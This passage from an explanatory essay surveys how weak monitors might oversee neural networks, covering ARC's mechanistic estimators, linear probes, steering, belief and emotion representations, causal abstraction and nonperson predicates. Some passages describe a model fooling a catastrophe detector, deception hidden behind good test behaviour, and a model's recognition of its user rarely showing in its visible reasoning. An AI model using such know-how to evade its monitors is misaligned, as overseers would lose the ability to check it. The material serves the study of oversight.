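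In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model had found and that they had checked in the proof language Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture for algorithms that can only query random functions, which makes the main version very likely false. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, because that principle only requires an estimator to equal sampling. Even without the counterexample, the substitute was imperfect, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their samples evenly, often beat random sampling in the same way without being mechanistic.

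Hilton and colleagues consider the result only a small setback for ARC's wider programme. But Christiano, who heads ARC, thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

### Finding the explanation and choosing what to estimate

Obfuscation alone doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the conjecture only requires that a suitable advice string exists. If somebody obfuscated the circuit that flips every bit so well that no efficient algorithm could find its structure, the advice string could still contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices for *V* to check, as with the obfuscated table of Alice's answers. To refute the conjecture, somebody would need circuits with property *P* that *V* can't distinguish from random ones even with the best possible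 advice string.

Obfuscation is a more serious problem for finding explanations. A monitor that sees only the finished circuit may have no practical way to recover the advice. This is a good reason to build explanations during training, though nobody has shown that doing so works for real networks. One of ARC's ideas is to use a compressed description of the weights as the explanation. ARC notes that this can fail if the network first computes a one-way function of its own weights, because the structure that matters may be in the function's output.

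Someone also has to specify what to estimate, and Winer lists a mathematically defined score for good behaviour among the things ARC's plan needs. In *Competing with sampling*, the score comes from a catastrophe detector, perhaps a group of AI systems that investigate each output at length. A good estimator could estimate how often the detector would raise an alarm, even if the detector is too slow to run on every output. But if the target can fool the detector, the estimate will correctly be low even if the outputs are catastrophic. ARC hopes to catch such cases by flagging outputs that pass the detector for an unusual reason, an idea related to its work on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows.

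Some of a network's behaviour can be explained only by facts about its training data. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of the text it learned from, and an explanation has to take that fact about the text as given. An explanation that also took "the model behaves well in tests" as given would miss any deception. ARC researchers hope to assume only facts about the data that are much simpler than the network, and to derive the rest of the behaviour from those. They have mostly postponed this problem until they can explain networks whose inputs follow a known formula.

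A mechanistic estimate would suit a nonperson predicate in one respect, because a monitor could use it to assess a network without running it. The monitor would still need a detector for persons, which could examine activations as well as outputs. An explanation built during training would also come too late for any person the network simulated during that training.

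## Reading a trained network with probes

Experiments have found that trained networks often store information in their activations in a form that a very small classifier can read. This helps a weak monitor because it can read a conclusion the network has already reached, such as that the user is about seventy, instead of doing the harder work of inferring it from the conversation.

The monitor can be much smaller than the model it reads. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has eight billion weights, and each of its layers produces 4,096 numbers per token. A classifier that reads one layer, with one weight for each number, does about one two-millionth of the arithmetic that the model does on the same token.

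### How a linear probe works

Researchers call a classifier of this kind a *linear probe*. To build one that detects whether a user is retired, a researcher would:

1. Choose a layer and a position in the text, such as the last token of the user's message.
2. Run the network on many conversations with users whose status is known, and record the activations at that point with a label, 1 for retired and 0 for not retired.
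3. Find the weights and the constant that make the probe's outputs match these labels as closely as possible.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on conversations that played no part in step 3.

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds a constant, which gives a score *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*. It converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), and classifies the user as retired if *p* is above 0.5, which happens when *z* is above 0. Step 3 minimises the average penalty. The penalty is −ln *p* for a retired user and −ln(1 − *p*) for anyone else, so it is largest when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

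Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the fitted weights are 2 and −2 with a constant of 0.

| User | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Retired? | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 1 | Yes | 4 | 0.98 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | Yes | 2 | 0.88 |
| Carl | 2 | 3 | No | −2 | 0.12 |
| Dora | 4 | 5 | No | −2 | 0.12 |

Neither activation alone separates the groups, because Dora's *x*₁ lies between Ann's and Ben's *x*₁, and Carl's *x*₂ lies between Ann's and Ben's *x*₂. But the difference between the two activations separates the groups perfectly. Geometrically, the weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

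A probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit on the training examples therefore means little when there are thousands of activations, so step 4 uses new conversations.

### Reading the network or reading the text

In 2024 Yida Chen and co-authors trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an earlier chatbot from Meta, to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used conversations in which language models played users with known attributes. The probes generally did better in later layers, and the best were right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then built a dashboard that showed people how the chatbot apparently represented them and let them change that representation, which also changed the chatbot's answers.

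*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reanalysed the accuracy figures with a classifier that never saw the network. The classifier counted short sequences in the text of the conversations and was right 92% to 98% of the time. The role-played users' wording revealed what the classifier had to predict, so a probe could score just as well by picking up that wording from the activations. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

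Garg proposes comparing every probe's score with a *floor*, the score that simple features of the input already give, and a *ceiling*, the best score that the full input allows. The useful number is (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). With a floor of 80% and a ceiling of 100%, a probe that scores 90% gets a value of 0.5.

Garg discusses a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, where a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" got only 74% of squares right, less than the 80% scored by a classifier that knows who placed each disc but ignores all the flips. Other researchers then relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and a linear probe got 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The network did represent the board, and the first probe scored poorly because its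 labels didn't match the network's encoding.

**Control tasks.** A probe can also learn the property from its own training examples instead of reading it from the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the network computed about the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to check whether a probe is reading information from the network or memorising its labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have computed them, so the probe can only succeed by memorising. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.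 If a probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the random one, its selectivity is only 5 points, and it may have reached 97% largely by memorising. Scores of 96% and 71% are much better evidence that the probe is reading information from the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the random control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task, so a probe does best there by memorising each word's label. Researchers now often design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether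 an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The study scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 of the study's main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

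Garg's floor is still needed even when a control task gives a good result. If Chen's conversations were given random labels, a probe would probably do no better than chance on new ones, because there are no repeated words whose labels it could memorise. A probe trained on the real labels would therefore look highly selective, even if it only picked up what the users had openly written.

### Changing the activations

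A network can also contain information it doesn't use. It might compute a user's age as a by-product of something else, with no effect on its output. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In *steering*, they add a multiple of some direction *d*, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*d*.

Dora's activations are 4 and 5. Adding 1.5 times the direction (1, −1) changes them to 5.5 and 3.5, which raises her score from −2 to 4. The probe now classifies her as "retired", but this follows from the arithmetic and would happen whether or not the network used those activations. If the network's own output also changes from suggesting job offers to suggesting pensions, that is evidence that the network uses them. A change of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect.

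In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used about 58,000 texts, nearly half from real conversations and the rest adversarial prompts. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and mood. They used the model's answers as labels because they wanted to find out what the model inferred about the user, even if it was wrong. The researchers then trained one linear map to compress a layer's activations to 128 numbers, and another to write those numbers into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained the maps to make the copy give the same answers as the original.

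In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through this interface changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute. Steering along directions taken from the raw activations changed 21%, and random directions changed 13%. Yet probes on the raw activations were slightly better at reading the attributes, so a property may be hard to change in the place where it is easiest to read. Changing one attribute also altered the answers about the others 37% of the time on average. In Qwen3-8B, even steering along random directions changed 27% of answers.

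Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts in which users stated their attributes or gave stereotyped cues. These probes had a macro-F1 score of 0.99 on similar prompts in Llama. They scored only 0.43 on attributes the model had inferred from natural conversations, while probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70. The model may therefore represent an attribute differently when a user states it than when the model infers it, which is another reason to be careful with results from role-played users.

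A model's inferences about a user affect what it does. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations that differed only in whether they contained an indirect demographic cue. Across five models, the strength of an internal signal correlated with how much the recommendations changed, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal often suppressed the effect better than instructing the model to ignore demographics. But whether they could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing another's depended heavily on the model and the attribute. Holmov and colleagues found that a model's inference about a user's intentions also affects whether it refuses a request.

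A monitor that reads only what a model writes could miss that the model has recognised its user. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude models that they were talking to various people. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 became 5 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. Two Claude models mentioned recognising the user in their visible reasoning in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. The researchers measured behaviour and not activations, so a probe for this kind of recognition would be a natural next step.

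### What another person believes

A model's representation of its user could be a short list of attributes. Tracking someone else's false beliefs is closer to what Yudkowsky worried about.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave the model Mistral-7B stories, each followed by a statement. In one such story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version, Noor doesn't see the swap. The story is followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For each of the model's attention units, or *heads*, the researchers trained one probe for whether the statement was true and another for whether Noor would think it was true.

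Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at telling what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. Steering these heads towards "true for Noor, false in reality" raised the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while steering them in random directions left it at 33%.

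The same steering lowered Mistral's accuracy on stories where Noor's belief was correct from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right still rose from 31% to 58%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering seems mostly to have made this model favour one kind of answer, without making it better at telling the two situations apart.

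Later work tested more models. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), representations of belief become more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. But representations of other people's beliefs still shift with changes in wording that shouldn't matter. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that linear probes could also read beliefs in models that process images and video as well as text.

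Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and worked out how a model arrives at such a belief. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They hypothesized that Llama-3-70B labels the characters, objects and drinks as first or second, uses "Carla" and "cup" to find the label "second", and then uses that label to fetch "coffee".

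To test this, they ran the model on another story in which Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token of that run into the original run about beer and coffee. If the activations hold the word "tea", the model should output "tea". If they hold only the label "first", it should output "beer", because beer is the first drink in the original story. Copying from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", which is not the right answer in either run. Copying from layers after 56 produced "tea". A general disruption of the activations would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so this result is much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a probe's accuracy.

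The model in these experiments works out Carla's belief by looking up an entry. The steps that Prakash and colleagues traced don't correspond to Carla seeing, remembering or deciding anything. However, each experiment used 80 very simple stories whose questions the model had answered correctly, and a lookup is enough to answer such questions. Predicting how a complicated person would behave over several weeks might require something more like a simulation.

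### Emotions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a direction for each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional text.

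These directions respond to more than emotional words. When a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, the "terrified" signal is much stronger if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. Steering also changes what the model does. Applying the "blissful" direction to the descriptions of some activities raised the model's preference for them by 212 Elo points on average, while applying the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303.

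The model uses one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. Both sets also appear in conversations between two invented people, so neither is specific to the user or to Claude. The signals mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If a story mentions a calm friend and later refers to her with the pronoun "her", the "calm" signal rises again at that word.

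Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that stays active even when a character is talking about something else. They trained a probe to distinguish 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogue. On held-out examples, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They don't rule out a lasting state, because the model could store one in a nonlinear form, or use attention to retrieve it from earlier parts of the text when needed.

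They do not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional resemblance to emotion is partial, because the signals influence outputs without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. The results do show that a frontier model uses quite abstract representations of mental states. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) lists similar findings for roles, personas and personality traits.

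### Finding properties that nobody has labelled

Unlike probes, which can find only what somebody thought to label, *sparse autoencoders* need no labels. *Position* (2025) explains in its primer that they are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a long list of *features*. The list might have 50,000 features, of which only 50 are active at once. A person or another AI then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and names it, for example "speaker is hiding anger". The features are often meaningful, but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how well the method works. The method can also miss things unpredictably, so a network could have a detailed model of a person even if the list has no feature for one.

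*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in ordinary language instead of as a list. One model turns an activation vector into a description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

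When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions indicated that it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. But the descriptions sometimes contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. The translators have the same architecture as the target, although the second uses only the target's earlier layers. The descriptions help a reader who lacks the skill to interpret activations, but producing them takes far more computing power than using a probe.

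### From representing a belief to simulating a person

None of these methods has detected a simulated person. A probe that reads a user's age shows that the network stores or computes that fact, but a diary can also store someone's age without simulating them. Even a probe that reads what Noor believes may be reading an entry that the model looked up. A table of Alice's recorded answers and a simulation of Alice could each have an activation that encodes her mood, so a probe for mood might score equally well on both.

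Experiments like those of Prakash and colleagues could in principle distinguish the two. A researcher could write a step-by-step account of how Alice perceives, remembers and decides, then predict the effect of swapping the activations for one step between runs. If the network behaved as predicted at every step, that would be good evidence that it was simulating her reasoning. So far, researchers have tested much simpler hypotheses, such as the one about first and second drinks. Even a successful test would not show whether the simulation was a person.

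A low score is even less informative for a nonperson predicate, which requires certainty that the property is absent. A linear probe may miss a property that is present because the labels don't match the network's code, as in Othello, or because the property depends nonlinearly on activations. If two activations are each 0 or 1, and the property is present exactly when they differ, no linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right. A more flexible probe could get all four, but it would also be better at learning to compute the property itself.

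A probe also needs activations, which exist only once the target is running. A monitor could read the early layers and stop the run at the first sign of trouble, which might limit the harm. But Yudkowsky wanted computations cleared before they run, and a monitor that relies on probes can't do that.

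## Is there a fact about what a computation represents?

A probe for whether a network models Alice can be right or wrong only if there is a fact about whether it does. Some philosophers doubt that there are such facts. They think that what a physical system computes depends on how somebody interprets it, and that if any interpretation is allowed, even a rock computes everything.

### How a rock could run any program

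The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave this argument in 1988. Take an automaton with three states that goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Now watch a rock for six minutes. Heat, light and gravity keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states *s*₁ to *s*₆ and label them like this:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
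| Rock's state | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₆ |
| Label | A | B | C | A | B | C |

Under these labels, the rock goes through the same states as the automaton, with "A" meaning "*s*₁ or *s*₄". With other labels, the rock's states over the same six minutes match part of a chess program or a simulation of Alice. Searle similarly claimed in 1990 that, under the right interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. If matching labels were enough to make something a simulation, every rock would be simulating Alice, so the rocks test would be unsound.

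In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what the rock happened to do. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go to C whenever it was in B, however it got there. If somebody had moved it into the sun in the third minute, it might have entered a state with no label. An automaton can also have rules for states that a particular run never visits, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

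Chalmers then shows that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. A clock goes through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial stays where it is set. A system with both gets every transition right for any automaton without inputs, because other dial settings can stand for the states that the run never visits. For automata with inputs, a dial and a record of every input are enough, provided the outputs are right. The record determines which state the automaton would be in, so we can label each possible record with that state. By this standard, a program that logs each number it receives and always prints 0 also implements a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. The table of Alice's answers, with a log of the questions, would likewise count as the simulation of Alice.

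To avoid this, Chalmers requires the system to have separate parts in separate places, each changing by the right rule. A log of questions doesn't have a separate part for each of Alice's memories. Somebody could still get around this requirement by making every part carry a record of all the others, but with three parts the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers would like to exclude even these impossibly large systems, but leaves open how.

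Not everyone accepts that unused transitions matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that, over a finite time, every open system goes through the states of a given program's run. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's argument that blocking an idle connection changes what a system *would* do without changing anything it does, and it is hard to believe that this could remove an experience. The objection has some force for consciousness, but much less for whether a network uses a user's age, because "uses" refers to what would happen if the age were different.

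Even a complete set of transitions may fit more than one interpretation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions a system that computes either AND or OR, depending on who uses its output. Suppose a gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several programs, and sees a problem only if every system implements all of them. The philosopher Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow one system to run several complex automata at once, and so perhaps to have several minds. A monitor that finds one harmless interpretation therefore still has to rule out every acceptable interpretation on which the computation is a person.

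### Interpretations that do the work themselves

Suppose somebody wants to use a waterfall to choose chess moves. They have to translate the position into a starting state of the water, then translate the final state back into a move. If they can label the water's states however they like, some translation will produce a good move, but they would have to find a good move first to work out that translation. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson conjectures that any chess program that uses a waterfall could play just as well without it.

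Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent means something only if translating between them takes less computing power than solving the problems themselves. Complexity theorists already follow this rule when they define the hardest problems in P as those into which every other problem in P can be translated. If the translation could take polynomial time, it could solve the original problem itself, and every problem in P would count as one of the hardest, so theorists usually limit the translator to very little memory.

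The rock fails this test because somebody would have to simulate Alice, working out what she would think at each step, before they could label its states as hers. If that simulation creates a person, she exists in the labelling rather than in the rock, so a monitor that searched for such labels might create her.

Aaronson's rule concerns problems whose size grows without limit, so it doesn't determine exactly how simple a translation must be for a particular network. Researchers who study networks have faced the same difficulty.

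### Causal abstraction

Suppose a network receives two pairs of shapes and has to determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or neither does. One algorithm compares the shapes within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. Another might reach the same answers without comparing the shapes in the first pair separately.

To find out whether the network uses the first algorithm, researchers swap activations between runs, as in the experiments on Carla's cup. They run the network on two matching pairs, then replace the activations that seem to hold the first pair's result with those from a run in which that pair didn't match. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "not alike". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps whose result the algorithm predicts correctly. If every swap gives the predicted result,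 the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

Trained networks rarely store such a result in dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap the values of one or more of these coordinates, then convert back to the original ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that no set of individual neurons worked for a network trained on this task, but a rotation of the coordinates did. Using an alignment map relaxes Chalmers's requirement of separate places, which brings back the triviality problem.

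Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
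- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations contain a complete record of the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's output and map to activations that produce it. This is very close to Chalmers's log of inputs. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's.

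The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. On the task with pairs of shapes, the comparisons had seemed to become hard to find in the third layer when the maps were rotations. With flexible nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer seemed to show where the network keeps the comparisons. Even on networks with random weights, accuracy exceeded 80%.

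They also used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model can't do this task, so the map must have been doing the computation, as the translator does with Aaronson's waterfall.

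However, one algorithm for the shapes task stayed near 50% with every map tested, probably because the maps were too small. The alignment also failed when the test sentences contained names not in the training sentences.

### Many explanations of one small network

Other ambiguities remain even with simple maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exactly one of A and B is true". One way to do this is to check that A or B is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "A without B" and for "B without A". Both methods are correct, but only the first computes whether A and B are both true.

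The researchers then searched for explanations of the network and found 85 parts that could each do the whole task alone. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, including some for each algorithm.

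As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Choosing the smallest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might be different, but they think anyone who claims so should show why.

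A monitor doesn't necessarily need a unique explanation. If all 45,543 explanations included a step that works out whether A and B are both true, the monitor could report that step with confidence. But only some of them do.

### Would a limit to simple maps solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. A linear map is too weak to do most tasks itself, so it fits Aaronson's rule. Information in linear form is also easy for the network to use, because the next layer starts by multiplying and adding. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own ability. Geiger and colleagues add that variables found with linear maps have helped predict what a model will do on new versions of a task.

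But a linear map can also make a model seem to use information that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English model that is normal except for one extra neuron, which registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose it holds −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, while a separate number direction holds −1 for a singular subject and leads to "are" if it is positive. A map can treat the sum of the two as one coordinate, which is −4 for "The man next to the counter" and 2 for "The woman next to the counter". Swapping the woman's 2 into the man's sentence raises the sum by 6. If the map splits the increase equally, the number direction rises from −1 to 2, and the model continues with "are" instead of "is".

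The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, which it never does in normal use. The researchers also found such features in trained models doing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing swap tests is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient.

If we allow only linear maps, we can also miss information that is there. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that store a sequence of symbols, using the direction of the activations to encode each symbol and their size to encode its position. No linear map can untangle the two. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, though a target under pressure to predict people while passing a linear test might still develop one. Sutter and Minder's team lean towards linear maps for their own experiments but admit they can't formally justify the preference.

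Geiger and colleagues prefer to let any reversible map count as an implementation and then ask which implementations explain anything. A good explanation predicts what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. They expect the right limit on maps to depend on the system and the purpose.

I think that is a good answer for most monitoring. It is a matter of fact whether a fitted rotation recovers users' ages, and whether swapping it changes the pension advice given to new users, whatever anyone means by "represents". But it is a poor answer for persons, because whether Alice exists surely doesn't depend on what a researcher wants to predict. Chalmers makes a similar point about banning "unnatural" labels. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural labels would have to be objective too.

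The choice of which maps to allow matters especially for a nonperson predicate. A predicate that allows every possible map can't classify even a rock as a nonperson, while one that allows only linear maps may misclassify a person whose thoughts the network stores in some other form.

### A person under encryption

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on data it can't decrypt. A toy version multiplies every number by a secret key, say 7. To add 3 and 5, the data's owner sends 21 and 35, the computer returns 56, and the owner divides by 7 to get 8. Real schemes are much harder to break and can multiply as well as add, so they can run any program, including a simulation of Alice. An obfuscated program gives readable answers, but with homomorphic encryption, even the answers look like random noise to anyone without the key.

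Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that the encrypted Alice would probably be conscious if an ordinary simulation of her would be. Taylor credits the thought experiment to Aaronson. The argument goes in small steps:

1. Suppose the key is next to the computer. Anyone can decrypt the results, which might include Alice's essays about her own consciousness. It would be strange if a company could get a simulated worker's output without any experience taking place, just by adding a layer of encryption.
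2. Move the key a centimetre away, then another, until it is a light-year away. No single centimetre seems able to end her experience.
3. Destroy the key. Her experience can't depend on a distant event that has no effect on her.

One could reject the first step by claiming that encryption changes the computation too much, or the last step by claiming that consciousness can depend on distant facts. Taylor finds both claims harder to believe than the conclusion, and infers that Alice would know things about her own mind that nobody could efficiently work out from a complete physical description of the computer. Taylor thinks this suggests there may be more to reality than physics.

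One commenter objects that the same could be true of a rainbow. The state of the air and light fixes how it looks, even if nobody can quickly calculate its appearance from the position of every particle. Taylor replies that it isn't clear the rainbow is hard to calculate, and that if it is, it raises the same puzzle. The commenter's point is enough to show that there can be a fact about what a computation represents that no efficient monitor can discover.

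Another commenter asks whether any string of bits would then encode every possible mind, since some key would decrypt it that way. This is the same problem as with the rock. A third suggests preferring interpretations with short descriptions, but that isn't enough by itself, because "read the time *n* from the clock, then simulate Alice for *n* steps" is a short description that finds Alice in any clock. Aaronson's rule distinguishes the clock from the encrypted simulation. The interpretation of the clock contains Alice's whole program and takes longer the longer she has been running, while decrypting one moment of the encrypted simulation uses none of her program and takes the same time at every step.

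The rule therefore separates the encrypted Alice from the rock, provided it only requires that a simple translation *exists*. If the monitor must also be able to find the translation, the encrypted computation no longer counts as Alice once somebody destroys the key, which is hard to defend if she was a person a moment earlier. A cautious monitor would answer "don't know" for any large encrypted computation unless somebody supplied the key.

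### Same behaviour, different causes

Theories of consciousness also differ on which facts matter. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, measured by a number called Φ. A network in which signals only move forward has a Φ of zero, so it is unconscious under this theory.

Suppose one unit keeps a running total by feeding its output back into itself and adding each new number. For a list of three numbers, three units in a row can replace it, each adding one number and passing the total on. The outputs are the same, but there is no longer a loop. In 2019 Doerig and co-authors used this *unfolding* to criticise theories of consciousness based on causal structure. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) explains that a system with no feedback and a Φ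 of zero can reproduce the behaviour of any conscious system with feedback. The two would give identical reports about their experience, so no experiment based on behaviour could confirm that one is conscious and the other isn't.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test integrated information theory, but the argument may rule out too much. The table of Alice's answers and the simulation of Alice also give identical reports. If identical reports rule out any scientific reason to treat two systems differently, a theory that distinguishes systems by their algorithms has the same problem as one that distinguishes them by their loops. To distinguish the table from the simulation, we have to accept evidence besides behaviour, such as what we know about human brains.

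*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) separates theories of consciousness on which the algorithm matters from those on which the physical causes matter, and notes that some can be read either way. For example, recurrent processing theory ties consciousness to feedback, which could be a loop in the program or in the hardware. A monitor can work from the code and activations if the algorithm matters, but it has to examine the chip if physical causes matter. In that case, the same program might be a person on one machine and not on another.

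A monitor could easily detect either kind of loop, but it couldn't tell which kind matters for consciousness. Until theorists agree, a sound nonperson predicate could clear only computations that every serious theory counts as unconscious. A small enough calculation might still pass, but a large forward-only simulation of Alice would not, even though its Φ is zero.

### Looking for a stable limit

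For properties simpler than personhood, researchers could test whether any limit on interpretations works. They could build some networks that definitely compute a variable and others that definitely don't. The second group would include networks with random weights, lookup tables with a log of their inputs, and networks with an inert neuron like the one that registers gender. The researchers would fix the permitted maps in advance and then apply several methods, some starting from a part of the network and others from a proposed algorithm. Under a good limit, the methods would find the variable in all the networks that compute it and in none of the others, and the result would hold for inputs not used to fit the map. This would extend the logic of control tasks from probes to whole explanations.

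The methods would only have to agree on whether the variable is there. Their verdict should also stay the same under changes that don't affect what the network does, such as rewriting it in different coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which such changes are guaranteed to preserve an explanation.

If verdicts stayed the same as researchers moved from rotations to slightly more flexible maps, that would be good evidence of a real fact about the network. If the verdicts kept changing, and researchers had no reason except taste to choose one limit on flexibility over another, "does this network model Alice?" might have no answer until somebody chose a limit. A nonperson predicate would then have to return "don't know".

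## Where the right answers for a monitor would come from

Even if there is a fact about what a network represents, training a monitor to detect it requires correctly labeled examples. Researchers who build probes for users' ages can get these from users whose ages they know. But a weak overseer most needs a monitor for the cases it can't judge itself, and it has no reliable labels for those.

### The diamond and the camera

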